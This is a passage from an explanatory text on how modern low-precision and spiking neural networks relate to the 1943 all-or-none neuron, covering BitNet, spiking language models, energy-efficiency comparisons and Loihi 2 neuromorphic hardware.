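All-or-none units are attractive again because they can reduce the energy used for arithmetic and moving data. If every input is 0 or 1, a computer can replace multiplication with addition and skip the zeros. To train such units, researchers usually apply the true threshold when calculating the output and treat it as a smooth curve when calculating the corrections.

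The most successful simplification has been to the weights. The *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025), by Shuming Ma and colleagues at Microsoft Research, describes a language model with two billion weights. Nearly all of them are −1, 0 or 1, so a connection inhibits, is absent or excites. The model averaged 54.2 on a set of standard tests, against 55.2 for Qwen2.5 1.5B, a conventional model of similar size. Its weights took up 0.4 gigabytes of memory, against 2.6 for the conventional model, not counting the table that represents words. The signals between its units, however, have eight bits, so a unit's output can take 256 values rather than two.

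A spiking network comes closer to the neuron of 1943 because its units send impulses over a series of time steps. But most of these units also accumulate input across steps, lose some of it in between, and reset after firing, which the second assumption of 1943 does not allow. In *Scaling Spike-Driven Transformer with Efficient Spike Firing Approximation Training* (2025), Man Yao and colleagues traced much of the accuracy gap between spiking and ordinary networks to binary firing. They trained their units with whole numbers instead and converted each number into a series of impulses afterwards. A network of ten million weights then beat the best earlier spiking network by 7.2 percentage points on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

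*SpikingBrain* (2025), a technical report from a group led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes large spiking language models with 7 and 76 billion weights, adapted from conventional ones. In the smaller model, about 69 per cent of the possible spikes did not occur, so suitable hardware could skip that work. On inputs of four million symbols, this model began to answer more than 100 times faster than a conventional model, mainly because it relates distant parts of the text in a way that needs less computation and does not require spikes. It scored somewhat below the model it was adapted from.

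Claims that spiking networks save energy should be tested against ordinary networks that carry the same information. A spiking unit that can fire up to seven times in seven steps sends one of eight possible counts, which an ordinary network can send at once as a three-bit number. Zhanglu Yan, Zhenyu Bai and Weng-Fai Wong made this comparison in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) and included the energy used to move data. They calculated that on typical spiking hardware with five to ten time steps, the spiking version saves energy only if units fire in fewer than about 6.4 per cent of the steps.

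Special chips can still have an advantage. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), Steven Abreu and colleagues ran a language model with 370 million weights on Intel's Loihi 2, a research chip designed for spiking networks. They reported up to three times the speed of a conventional model on a small graphics processor, with half the energy use. That model is tiny by current standards, and its units send graded values along with their spikes. Commercially, such chips are used mostly in sensors that have to run constantly on very little power. The Dutch company Innatera, for example, launched a spiking microcontroller for these devices in 2025.

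Some current spiking networks do not learn. Bradley Theilman and James Aimone of Sandia National Laboratories used Loihi 2 to solve the equations engineers use for heat flow and stress, and published the method in 2025 as *Solving Sparse Finite Element Problems on Neuromorphic Hardware*. They calculated the network's connections from the equations and left them fixed. Training is unnecessary when the designer already knows exactly what the network should compute.
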